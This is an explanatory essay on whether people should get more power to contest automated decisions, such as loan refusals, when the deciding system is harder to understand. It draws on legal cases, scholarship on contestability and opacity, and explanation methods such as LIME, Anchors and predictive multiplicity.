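# Should People Have More Power to Contest Automated Decisions When the AI System Is Harder to Understand?

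## What does it mean to contest an automated decision, and what makes a system opaque?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about individual people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a public agency pays them a benefit. Some of this software applies rules that people wrote, but much of it now applies patterns that a machine-learning program found in records of past cases. Such a program can be accurate even if no one can explain in detail how it gets from the facts of a case to its answer. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. The *decision maker* is the bank, employer or agency that uses the system and is accountable for its results.

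Lawmakers already treat the chance to object as a safeguard. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and Australia's government made "contestability" one of the eight principles of its AI ethics framework. A more ambitious idea is that people should have more power to object when a system is harder to understand, to make up for having less to base an argument on. Whether that is right depends on what "power to object" and "hard to understand" mean, and people use both phrases in several ways.

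### One applicant, three refusals

Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application. It might do so in any of three ways.

With a *published points table*, the bank scores applicants on income, length of credit history, existing debts and missed payments, and lends to anyone with 60 points or more. The table is on its website. The applicant gets 54. She can redo the sum herself, and when she does, she finds that she lost ten points for a missed payment that she says belongs to someone else with the same name.

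With a *secret points table*, everything is the same, including the disputed entry and the 54 points, except that the bank treats the table as a trade secret. She receives only a letter of refusal.

With a *learned model*, the bank uses a large machine-learning model instead of a table. The model estimates the probability that she will repay from several hundred facts about her, and the bank refuses everyone below a fixed cut-off. The bank is willing to show her everything it has, but its own developers cannot say why she fell below the cut-off.

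German credit scoring comes close to the two tables. According to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), critics long called the score of SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, a "black box", and in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice was examining how far the bureau had to explain its method to the people it scored. By then, according to Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the bureau had introduced a new score that consumers can calculate themselves. SCHUFA advertises it as the first completely transparent credit score in the world. It uses twelve criteria, while the old one used about 100. But journalists at two German news organisations found that the bureau also runs other models, some more complex and one for mortgages, according to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026).

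### Contesting, and three things it is not

To contest a decision is to challenge it after the fact as wrong or unlawful, and to ask for someone to review, correct or withdraw it. "Wrong" can mean more than one thing, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers a notation that separates the meanings. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. Let y be 1 if she would in fact repay and 0 if she would not. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for someone with her characteristics x, and let τ be the probability above which the bank has chosen to lend. The refusal is wrong in the stronger sense if y = 1, because she would have repaid. It is wrong in the weaker sense if p(x) > τ, because she met the bank's own standard for lending, whether or not she would have repaid.

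The bank knows neither y nor p. It has an estimate of p and her characteristics as recorded in its files. So a refusal can be wrong because the file is wrong (the other woman's missed payment) or because the estimate is wrong (the model is inaccurate for people like her). Both tests measure the decision against the bank's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside the complaint that those aims are unjust or the cut-off too strict. But an applicant may well want to appeal to standards other than the bank's, and Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, list discrimination first among the grounds for a challenge.

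Contesting a decision takes more than receiving an explanation, though people often treat the two as the same. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She now understands the decision, but she cannot check the data behind it, try out changes, or compare herself with similar applicants, and the lender chose what to tell her. This gap is easy to miss with the published table, which both explains the decision and lets her check it, but it is clear when the table is secret. If the bank writes "we refused you because of a missed payment", she can dispute the entry, but she cannot tell whether it took two points or ten off her score, and so whether correcting it would have got her the loan.

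*Recourse* is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time, such as paying off a credit card before reapplying for a loan. It often takes the form of a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if her income had been $5,000 higher. This advice presupposes that the refusal was correct, and the applicant has to become someone who will repay and whom the bank will believe. If she contests the refusal, she claims that she is already that person and that the bank has to change something.

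Huang and Grote point out that this makes the two relationships quite different. Recourse is cooperative. A challenge is adversarial, and a bank that helps an applicant find its mistake may be helping her to a legal claim. The two also call for different facts. Good advice on recourse leaves out whatever she cannot change, such as her age or her ethnic origin, and those are the features she would need to ask about if she suspected discrimination. (Even a well-chosen counterfactual may fall short of proving an error.)

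Routine human oversight is the third thing people mistake for contesting. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, sets out the usual terms. A human "in the loop" makes the decision with the system's advice, a human "over the loop" watches and can step in, and a process with the human "out of the loop" runs more or less alone. A loan officer who signs off every refusal before the letter goes out is in the loop, but the applicant does not know that the officer has her file and has no chance to mention her namesake. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, conclude from the literature that such an officer gives her little protection without the authority and additional information needed to depart from the system's suggestion. Even an officer with both is not hearing a challenge, because on their account a challenge requires an exchange of arguments between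 the person and whoever controls the system.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

Huang and Grote define a decision as contestable when the decision subject receives enough information to support a demand that it be revoked. They use "revoked" loosely, to cover review, correction, reconsideration and a fresh run of the procedure. Their decision subject is a layperson, possibly with expert help, who faces one past decision. For simplicity, they also assume that no human took part in making it. They use "justification" for the separate question of whether a bank should use such a model at all, and whether the model is reliable and fair across all applicants. Developers and decision makers are responsible for showing that a model is reliable, while the decision subject has to detect the error in her own case.

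Alfrink and colleagues treat contestability as a continuing relationship between the people a system affects and the humans who control it. The relationship includes a procedure and begins before the system exists. From a review of research from 2016 to 2021, they identified five features a contestable system should have: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. They also identified six practices for the organisation behind the system, ranging from precautions at the planning stage to third-party oversight. On this view, before the first application came in, borrowers' groups could argue with the bank over which facts it should score.

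Huang and Grote reject the broad notion for two reasons. The information that justifies a model for a whole population may be very different from what one person needs to understand and challenge one decision, and using a single word for both makes it harder to work out which safeguards to build. They seem right about the loan case. A bank could consult borrowers for a year and still leave this applicant with nothing to say about her 54 points. But information alone is not enough, because she might have proof that the missed payment was not hers and find that nobody has a duty to read it. Huang and Grote accept this, saying that information serves only "as a basis" for a challenge, which also needs background conditions such as suitable laws. It is therefore sensible to keep their focus on one past decision about one person, and to count everything that determines whether a challenge to it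 can succeed as part of the *power to contest*.

Organisations outside the universities disagree about the concept too. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on its AI ethics framework. Some submitters valued contestability in itself, and a couple of them saw it as a democratic right. Others valued it as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. Both groups shared the view that it protects individuals against a stronger party, and several submitters added that opaque systems widen the gap in power. Most pictured people following the procedures they already use against human decisions, first complaining to the decision maker and then going to an ombudsman, regulator or court.

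National Australia Bank went further and wanted accountability and liability to apply consistently to human and AI decisions. Taken strictly, that rules out extra rights because a system is opaque. Lyons and colleagues caution that academics and companies wrote most of the submissions, so the people worst affected by these systems had little input.

### What the power to contest consists of

The power to contest a decision has seven parts, which the applicant needs roughly in order. She first needs *notice* that the bank has decided, that it used a scoring system, and that she may object. Without notice, she may blame the refusal on bad luck and go elsewhere. She then needs *information*. The published table lets her identify the one line and ten points she disputes, instead of writing only that she considers herself creditworthy.

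The *admissible grounds* determine which complaints count. If the bank considers only complaints about wrong data, she can complain about the missed payment, but not that the table penalizes recent immigrants with short credit histories too heavily. This restriction limits her most with the learned model, where every entry in her file may be accurate and the fault may lie in how the model uses them.

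The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the facts stay unclear. Suppose the company that reported the payment no longer has its records. The refusal stands if she must prove that the payment was someone else's, but is overturned if the bank must prove that it was hers. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much evidence she needs. The *triggering standard* is enough evidence to start a review, and the *overturning standard* is the larger amount needed to reverse the decision. A letter showing that a namesake lives in the same town might meet the triggering standard but fall far short of the overturning standard. Their definition of contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review.

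The *reviewer* also matters, because a clerk who runs the same file through the same table will get 54 again. Alfrink and colleagues require a reviewer with the authority and the ability to change the result. Some of the Australian submissions favoured a reviewer inside the organisation, which is best placed to reverse its own decision, while others called for an independent one.

The *remedy* is what our applicant gets if she wins. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. Our applicant wants a new decision based on correct data, and she wants the entry removed before she applies to another bank. The last element is *suspension*, which means putting the decision on hold during the review. This matters little for a new loan, since the bank is unlikely to lend the money before the review ends. If the bank were calling in a loan she already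 had, suspension could matter more than anything else on the list.

Stewart describes the points where challenges break down as stages in a pipeline, where failure at any one stage blocks the whole challenge. A bank that hands over its table but gives its reviewer no authority does not help the applicant. However, strength in one part can partly offset weakness in another. An applicant who does not carry the burden of proof can manage with less information, so it is worth asking whether stronger rights could make up for an opaque system.

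### Where opacity comes from, and what removes it

Chesterman sorts the three sources of opacity by what the law can do about each. The simplest is secrecy, which a court order can remedy. Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. The company regarded its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program calculated the scores. One of the COMPAS scores comes from an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. A court could follow that equation if it had the weights, so COMPAS was in effect a points table kept secret.

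The second source of opacity is lack of expertise. If the bank had sent the applicant ten thousand lines of program code instead of a table, it would have hidden nothing from her, but she would have understood the decision no better. Chesterman includes in this category old systems that many people have extended over the years. An expert can remove this kind of opacity if somebody pays for one.

A learned model can also be opaque because it is complex. Chesterman calls such systems naturally opaque and gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. Even if a court orders the bank to hand over the whole model and an expert studies it, the expert will not find the reason for the refusal. Chesterman thinks the remaining options are to find new forms of explanation, to accept that some decisions have none, or to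 keep machines away from certain decisions. Sources of opacity can also overlap. If the bank kept its learned model secret, the model would still be too complex to explain after a court ordered the bank to disclose it.

"Neither" needs a qualification, which depends on what it means to understand a result. Vaassen (2022), who worries in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity stops people from steering their own lives, defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. A person can therefore understand a result without knowing how the system works inside, just as a listener can understand what a volume control does without knowing anything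 about amplifiers.

By that definition, the learned model is not completely opaque. Its developers can delete the missed payment from the applicant's file, keep everything else fixed, and run the model again. If she now clears the cut-off, they have found one cause of the refusal, which she can understand as well as they can. They still don't know how several hundred facts work together, or whether the pattern is sound. Chesterman's verdict therefore holds for the full workings of such a model, but not for every cause of a single result, and a court order that let the applicant's expert run such tests would be of some use.

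Under Vaassen's definition, opacity is also a matter of degree, since a person may know only some of the causes, and it is relative to a particular person. The secret table is opaque to the applicant but clear to the employee who maintains it. Publishing the table may not be enough to make it clear to the applicant. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints about SCHUFA's new score from people whose ratings had dropped although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These are complaints rather than survey results, and some of the anger is surely about the lower rating itself. Still, some people could not say why their rating had dropped, even though anyone can calculate the formula. A rule that gave people more rights against more opaque systems would therefore have to specify whose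 understanding counts. The published table might be opaque to an applicant who is bad with figures but clear to her adviser, while the learned model would be opaque to both of them and to the bank's own reviewer.

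## Why should opacity bear on the power to contest at all?

When a bank uses a learned model to reject an applicant, she knows less about her case than an applicant who can read the points table used to score her. The bank may seem to owe her something in return, but not obviously a stronger right to challenge the decision. It might instead owe her an explanation or a more accurate model. Or perhaps extra procedural protection should go to whoever stands to lose most, whatever software the decision maker uses.

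### A challenge in place of an explanation

The philosopher Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, makes the most direct case for a link. Walmsley separates "outward" transparency, which is honesty about what a system is for, what it can do and whether one is dealing with a machine, from "functional" transparency about its inner workings. Any decision maker can be honest, but with a learned model nobody may be able to supply the functional kind. The argument then runs:

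1. Transparency about decisions matters largely because it helps to secure fairness, justice and impartiality.
2. Nobody can make the inner workings of some systems transparent.
3. A person does not need to know exactly how a system reached a decision in order to challenge it as mistaken or unfair.
4. So for those systems, a means of challenge is an acceptable alternative to transparency.

Walmsley offers this idea tentatively and compares the challenge to a right of reply or to cross-examination. Some defendants could not use cross-examination to challenge their COMPAS scores.

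The third premise holds only for some complaints. Our applicant can say that the missed payment is not hers without seeing the model, but she cannot say that it gives too much weight to a short credit history, because she does not know how much weight it gives. The European Commission's expert group on AI, which Walmsley quotes, wanted the decision process to be explicable so that people could contest the result. Walmsley also concedes that unfairness to one person is harder to confirm than unfairness to a group. Statistics can show that a lender treats one ethnic group worse, but the lender can often defend any single refusal plausibly.

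Walmsley describes three forms the challenge could take. A judge could treat a risk score as one piece of evidence among others, alongside the defendant's arguments. Developers could ask users what seems fair while they are still building the system. And a system could learn from successful challenges, much as Spotify learns from the songs a listener dislikes. Only the judge's hearing does anything for the person whose case is at issue, since the consultation comes before her case and the learning helps whoever applies next. (Walmsley admits that the Spotify comparison is limited, because a defendant and the state want different things.)

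Walmsley also argues only that people should have *a* means of challenging opaque systems, whereas a scaling rule gives them *more* power to contest as opacity grows. His argument supports that rule only if the extra power works without the information that opacity hides, and some of it won't. A longer hearing is of little use to an applicant who has nothing to say at it. But if the bank has to prove that the refusal was right, or if a reviewer decides the case afresh from her payslips without seeing the model's score, she can win while knowing very little. Walmsley's argument is therefore a good reason to strengthen only the parts of the power to contest that don't depend on what the applicant knows.

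### Who else would notice the mistake?

A second case for scaling treats the applicant as a source of information:

1. Opacity hides a system's mistakes from the developers, managers and auditors who might otherwise catch them.
2. The person affected knows things about her own case that they do not, and has a reason to speak up.
3. So the more opaque the system, the more her challenge is worth as a check on it.

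Writing for the Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) told courts to weigh three factors when they decide what procedure the US Constitution requires before the government takes something from a person. The factors are the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of additional safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The test does not bind private companies such as banks, but anyone designing an appeal has to weigh much the same factors.

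Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it proposed to stop the payments because it considered him no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. The payments stopped anyway, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

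He lost, partly because he had been able to see so much of the agency's evidence. The agency gave claimants a summary of the evidence and let their representatives read everything it had relied on. Powell thought this allowed a claimant to "mold" his argument to the points that mattered, so a hearing beforehand would add little. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the court did require a hearing before a city cut off welfare payments. As the computer scientist Bellovin points out in *Contestability*, one of the court's principles in that case was that the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it to be untrue.

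Suppose that the agency had used a learned model to predict recovery, and that its letter had told Eldridge only that his score was too low. He would not have known that his back was the issue, so he would not have thought to mention arthritis. The benefit at stake would be the same, but he would have lost one of the safeguards that made a hearing seem unnecessary, so the case for a hearing looks stronger on the court's own reasoning.

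It may not be stronger, though, because the test also considers whether a hearing would help. In an invented example, five decisions in every hundred are mistaken, and each mistake costs the claimant $10,000. With a clear system, staff catch four of the five mistakes and hearings catch half of what remains, which saves claimants an average of $50 per decision. With an opaque system, staff catch only one of the five. If hearings still catch half of the remaining four, they save $200 per decision. But if claimants can expose only one mistake in ten because they don't know what counted against them, hearings save just $40. In that case, if hearings cost $45 per decision, the agency should hold them for the clear system but not for the opaque one. Like Walmsley's argument, the error argument therefore justifies more procedure only if the procedure can find the additional mistakes that opacity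 leaves.

### Power that has to answer to someone

The premise of the legitimacy argument is that anyone who exercises power over a person must answer to her for it. They can do so by giving her reasons or by having someone impartial review her case. A decision maker that cannot give reasons must therefore offer a review, whether or not reviews catch mistakes.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that opacity is a defect of legitimacy in its own right. Legitimacy here means a widespread belief among people that those with power over them use it rightfully. Research on procedural justice finds that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they get an explanation they can follow, so an accurate decision without one still looks arbitrary. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri suggests substitutes, including published principles for the whole system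 and a "credible second look", with short deadlines, an impartial reviewer with access to the record, and effective remedies.

This version relies on people's beliefs about power, which can be mistaken. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal forms without guaranteed rights or independent courts made Chinese respondents see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. If legal forms alone can make people believe that power is legitimate, that belief does not show that anyone has treated the applicant properly. Abiri warns against theatrical appeals, mainly because people may see through them. But a sham appeal would still be wrong if it fooled everybody. Explaining why requires the moral premise that the bank owes the applicant an answer, whether or not she would be content without one.

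The law professor Huq (2020) questions that premise in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He doubts that people have a weighty interest in taking part in decisions for its own sake. The clearest place to look for such an interest in American law is the right to counsel, but Huq observes that most defendants use it to have a lawyer speak for them. He thinks the law protects the choice of a representative. He admits he has no complete reply to someone who simply insists that a legitimate state must involve people personally. But answerability doesn't require personal involvement, because a lawyer, a union or an ombudsman could demand the answer on the applicant's behalf, and the bank would still have to give it.

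A duty to answer also applies to the published table, so the legitimacy argument mostly supports a minimum right to challenge every system. It supports greater power to contest systems that are harder to understand only because opacity removes one of the two ways to meet that duty.

### What an appeal cannot give back

Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is the most reliable method anyone could devise. Applicants who dislike the result can have a non-AI process reconsider them, the government accepts responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. So a student who hopes for a government career cannot tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a term abroad, or whether dropping the student union for an extra mathematics course was a mistake.

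The objection to Walmsley, then, is that people need to know what affects important decisions in order to plan their lives, and a right to challenge a decision afterwards does not give them that knowledge. So a right to challenge, however strong, cannot fully replace transparency. Vaassen adds that a person who does not know how to bring about an outcome is less responsible for it, which should worry anyone who wants to hold people to the consequences of their choices.

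This seems correct, and it limits what we can claim for a scaling rule. If our applicant wins her challenge, she gets this loan, but she still does not know what to do before she applies for a mortgage. It would be a mistake to let a bank keep its model opaque in exchange for offering generous appeals. Vaassen proposes finding out which changes in the inputs reliably go with changes in the result, and telling people about several of them so that each can choose what suits her circumstances. A bank could do this much more easily than it could explain the whole model. The drawback is that people can game what they know about. Walmsley mentions job applicants hiding the words "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in white text on their CVs to get past screening software.

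But Vaassen's argument gives no reason to weaken people's power to challenge decisions. A person who has to plan without knowing how a system decides is more likely to be unprepared for its decision, and she needs a way to dispute it as well as better information for next time.

### Human deciders are opaque too

Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Vaassen recounts, maintain that human and bureaucratic decisions can be as complex and mysterious as an algorithm's. When a hiring committee rejects an applicant, it tells her that her references were unconvincing, and she doesn't ask what happened in the members' brains. If people accept that kind of explanation from a committee, the objection goes, they can't reasonably demand more from a machine, or claim extra rights when they don't get it.

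Huq concludes that neither human nor algorithmic decisions are systematically more opaque, and even suggests that there may be more ways to check the algorithm. Human decision makers can be insincere about their reasons, and companies can use contracts to keep what their employees know secret, just as they use trade-secret law for software. But an investigator can rerun an algorithm with one input changed, which is hard to do with a loan officer.

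Günther and Kasirzadeh reply, again according to Vaassen, that a double standard would be justified. It could be supported by the fact that people explain human decisions by citing beliefs and aims, which many philosophers deny current algorithms have. Another difference matters more for a challenge, which is that a loan officer may reconsider when the applicant explains about her namesake, while a scoring model has no input for her explanation.

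A scaling rule can avoid the double standard by depending on how opaque a decision is, whether a person or a machine made it. An employer whose interview panel relied on a feeling about the candidate would then face a stronger challenge than one whose panel kept score sheets, which is not an absurd result. Courts already treat human opacity somewhat like this. As Huq notes, they have built elaborate rules of evidence for evaluating what people say, and those rules would have little purpose if anyone could see into a witness's mind. So the objection defeats a rule that applies only to machines, but it gives some support to a rule that covers opaque decisions by people too.

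### Would a good justification be enough?

Another objection is that transparency is the wrong thing to ask for, because a challenge is about whether the model's answer is right, not how the model reached it. Suppose the bank can show from the applicant's payslips and debts that she could not keep up the repayments. That justifies the refusal, even if the model relied on her postcode. A full account of the model might show her that her postcode lowered her score without showing whether she can afford the loan. On this view, the bank owes her a justification, and once she has it, the model's opacity should not affect her rights.

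This argument has considerable merit, because a justification based on her payslips gives the applicant something definite to dispute, and a bank that can supply one has removed much of the disadvantage that a scaling rule is supposed to offset. But a bank might refuse her because of her ethnic origin and then find a legitimate ground that would also have supported the refusal. Most people would say that she has still been wronged and that she needs to uncover the real basis of the decision. A bank could also hold her to a higher standard than her neighbour and give each of them a reasonable-sounding justification, and she could not tell because she sees only her own letter.

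More seriously, there may be no justification apart from the model. Walmsley, following the philosopher Scott Robbins, points out that people turn to machine learning partly because they do not already know which considerations matter. If the bank could show from her payslips alone whether she would repay, it would hardly need several hundred facts about her. An independent justification is therefore hardest to find in the cases where the model adds most to human judgment.

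### If the system is reliable, why ask how it works?

Huq's positive proposal leads to the most serious objection to scaling. He considers decisions that public bodies make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and argues that for tasks a person or a machine could do, the machine will often make fewer errors of both kinds. One study he cites found that a forecasting tool could halve the rate of repeat offending among people released after domestic violence arraignments, from 20% to 10%. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up an effective tool for locating defective water pipes under pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer of them. His conclusion is that people should have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Applied to opacity, the reasoning would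 be:

1. What a person can fairly demand is a method of decision that makes as few errors as practicable.
2. Testers can measure a system's errors without knowing how it works.
3. So once they have shown that it is reliable, its opacity gives her no further claim.

Part of the answer is that Huq is arguing against replacing machines with humans, and a power to contest doesn't require that. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", and notes that he concedes machines may do worse at some decisions. A person contesting a bank's decision might want the bank to correct her file and rerun the same model.

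Calibration also doesn't ensure that a score is accurate for each individual. In the usual statistical sense, a score is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 60% chance of repaying, about 60% repay. Suppose a hundred applicants get that score and the bank's cut-off τ is 70%. Fifty of them have a true probability p(x) of 90%, and the other fifty have one of 30%. The average is 60%, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but the bank refuses all hundred, including the fifty who comfortably met its standard. Checking the score's calibration would not reveal this, but someone who knows the circumstances of one of those fifty might be able to point out the error.

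Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a different doubt about measured reliability. They argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. A model may predict missed payments very well when the question was whether to give someone a second chance after an illness. Testing the model's predictions would not reveal this mismatch.

Huq's side of the argument is strong here, however, because individual challenges can introduce errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes an imagined appeal process for school grades that mostly wealthy parents use. If their children deserved the low grades and fallible human reviewers raise them anyway, the appeals add errors. The essay concludes that review must look at how the whole tool performs and not only at single cases. That is a reason to have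 both kinds of review. Testing the whole tool can show that it fails a group of people, but the applicant is the one who knows that the missed payment belongs to somebody else.

### Stakes, errors and what cannot be undone

The remaining objection is that some people should have more power to contest than others, but opacity should not determine who. On this view, people should have more power to contest a decision when a mistake would be more harmful, more likely or harder to reverse, and opacity is none of these things. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), which asks when a data-driven rule treats an individual properly, proposes three factors other than opacity: individualization, uncertainty and harm.

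The law offers support for basing the power to contest on what a person stands to lose. The main difference between Eldridge and the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* was need, since losing welfare could leave them with nothing to live on while they waited. Simple systems can also do serious harm. Bellovin describes *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which Michigan denied people public assistance because an ordinary database, with no AI in it, wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies. A federal court held that the state had denied them due process. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple income averaging to claim money back from welfare recipients, was also hard to contest. By contrast, people don't need a tribunal to challenge song recommendations, even if the model that makes them is inscrutable.

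Opacity cannot be the only variable, and stakes probably matter more. But the alternatives are harder to apply than they seem. Stopping Eldridge's payments was reversible in principle, because a claimant who eventually won would get the arrears. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that in the meantime the family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The error rate is hard to establish. The parties in that case offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. A lender has even less to go on, since it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

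### With stakes and error rate held fixed

Suppose somebody does know that two lenders each refuse 1,000 people for loans of the same size, and that 50 of each lender's refusals are mistakes. One lender uses the published table and the other uses a learned model.

At the first lender, the woman with the namesake can show that the disputed entry is why she was refused the loan. People refused because the table scores short credit histories too low can also see the line responsible, and a consumer group can object to it on behalf of them all. At the second lender, the woman cannot show why she was refused, and someone with an accurate file but a wrong result from the model sees no sign of an error. Fewer of the 50 will therefore object, and those who do will have less evidence. Both lenders began with the same number of errors, but more will go uncorrected at the second.

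Opacity lowers the chance that anyone will find a given mistake and be able to prove it. The applicant bears that loss, although the lender chose the model and profits from it. Huq quotes the computer scientist Joshua Kroll's view that a system's inability to provide explanations is "merely a design choice". That goes too far for some models, but a lender can usually decide whether to use a model that is hard to explain, and can keep better records if it does. It is fair to make the lender bear more of the resulting uncertainty, and doing so would give it a reason to prefer a simpler model that performs as well.

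This is a reason to adjust the parts of the power to contest that deal with finding and proving mistakes, such as the triggering standard, the burden of proof and what the reviewer may inspect. It doesn't justify a larger remedy or a longer suspension, which should depend on the stakes, because a wrongly refused loan harms the applicant just as much whether the lender used a table or a model.

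## Can a person challenge a decision that nobody can explain?

When a model is opaque, fewer people at the bank will notice a mistake, so the applicant has more need to challenge the decision. She also has less information to argue with, which makes the challenge harder to win. *Contesting Automated Decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) concludes that an effective challenge needs much more than disclosure of the algorithm. Opacity is only one obstacle, and a model may also rely on accidental correlations or biased processes that she would struggle to recognise.

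Suppose the bank has refused the applicant, the model's developers cannot say why, and all anyone can do is give the model a file and see the result. The applicant can still prove quite a lot, though seldom with the kinds of explanation that researchers usually recommend.

### What she would have to prove

Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal *normatively incorrect* if the applicant would have repaid, and *epistemically incorrect* if her true probability of repaying, p(x), is above the bank's cut-off τ. The bank's actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability, p̂(x̃), where x̃ stands for her characteristics as recorded in the bank's files. The bank approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ. She therefore has grounds to challenge a refusal if the estimate or the file is wrong by enough to change the decision.

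They add two weaker findings, which concern people like her and not necessarily her. That gives four levels of contestability.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Facts the model never saw |
| Epistemic | Her true characteristics put her above the cut-off | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere" contestable | The model decides wrongly about some possible applicant close to her | Some explanations that clash with sound common sense |
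| "Somewhere" inaccurate | The model's probability is off for some possible applicant close to her, perhaps without changing any decision | Other explanations that clash with sound common sense |

Only the top two give her grounds to have the refusal reversed. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so an error about a similar applicant doesn't show that the decision about her was wrong.

### Why explanations show only an error nearby

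Many researchers have hoped that an explanation would let people catch a model doing something absurd. An example from Freiesleben and colleagues looks promising. They trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 1,000 German credit records. It rejected one applicant who had asked for 1,344 in credit but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

This counterfactual explanation, that a slightly larger loan would have been approved, conflicts with common sense for two reasons. The two requests are almost identical, and the larger loan should if anything be harder to get. But if both requests deserve the same answer, we know only that one of the two answers is wrong, and it might be the hypothetical approval rather than the actual refusal.

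Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with an invented bank. Each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 that is her true probability of repaying, and the cut-off for approval is 0.5. The bank's model outputs twice the number if it is below 0.5, and twice its distance from 1 if it is above. The model therefore approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else. An applicant at 0.2 learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26, and she correctly says that the two cases deserve the same decision. But both are below the cut-off, so the model is right to refuse her and wrong to approve the person at 0.26.

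LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a person's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate whether raising an input raises or lowers the model's estimate for similar files. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight. If larger loans lower the chance of repayment, and if the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates for similar files must be wrong. The decisions on those files may still all be right. At the invented bank, the estimates wrongly fall as applicant quality rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the model correctly approves all of these applicants.

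A third method, Anchors, searches for a short rule that almost guarantees the model's decision for people similar to the applicant. On the credit records, it produced a rule that combined the state of the applicant's checking account with a loan of more than 31.5 months. The model refused all 83 people in the training data who fitted this rule. Someone might reply with another rule, that applicants with enough savings should get loans of that length. Ten people fitted both rules, so if the second rule is right, the model is wrong about people who fit both.

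The published theorem about anchors is weaker than it could be. If a human rule is sufficient for approval and the applicant satisfies it, then her refusal is wrong, and she doesn't need an anchor to show it. (In the paper's counterexample, the person doesn't satisfy the human rule.) But she lacks proof that the rule is sufficient. For example, a very high salary may seem sufficient for a loan even if her debts justify a refusal.

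These conflicts should still be grounds for a review. Huang and Grote's triggering standard requires only enough evidence to start one, and an applicant who finds that she would have got the loan by asking for slightly more money has surely met it. In this case a review might have uncovered a larger problem. The decision tree was less accurate on the test data (68%) than approving everybody would have been (70%).

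### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, such as the random number that starts the training. Different choices would have produced models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about some people. This is called *predictive multiplicity*, and Freiesleben and colleagues regard it as stronger evidence than any of the explanations above.

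Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 38 approve the applicant while 62 refuse her. By the bank's own standard, one answer is correct. If it is approval, 62 models are wrong about her. If it is refusal, 38 are. At least 38 of the 100 are therefore wrong whatever the truth is, and the chance that a model drawn at random is wrong about her is at least

min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38.

The bound assumes that her file is accurate, that the 100 models are a random sample of what the bank's development process could have produced, and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. With a limited sample, the bound will be a little too low on average.

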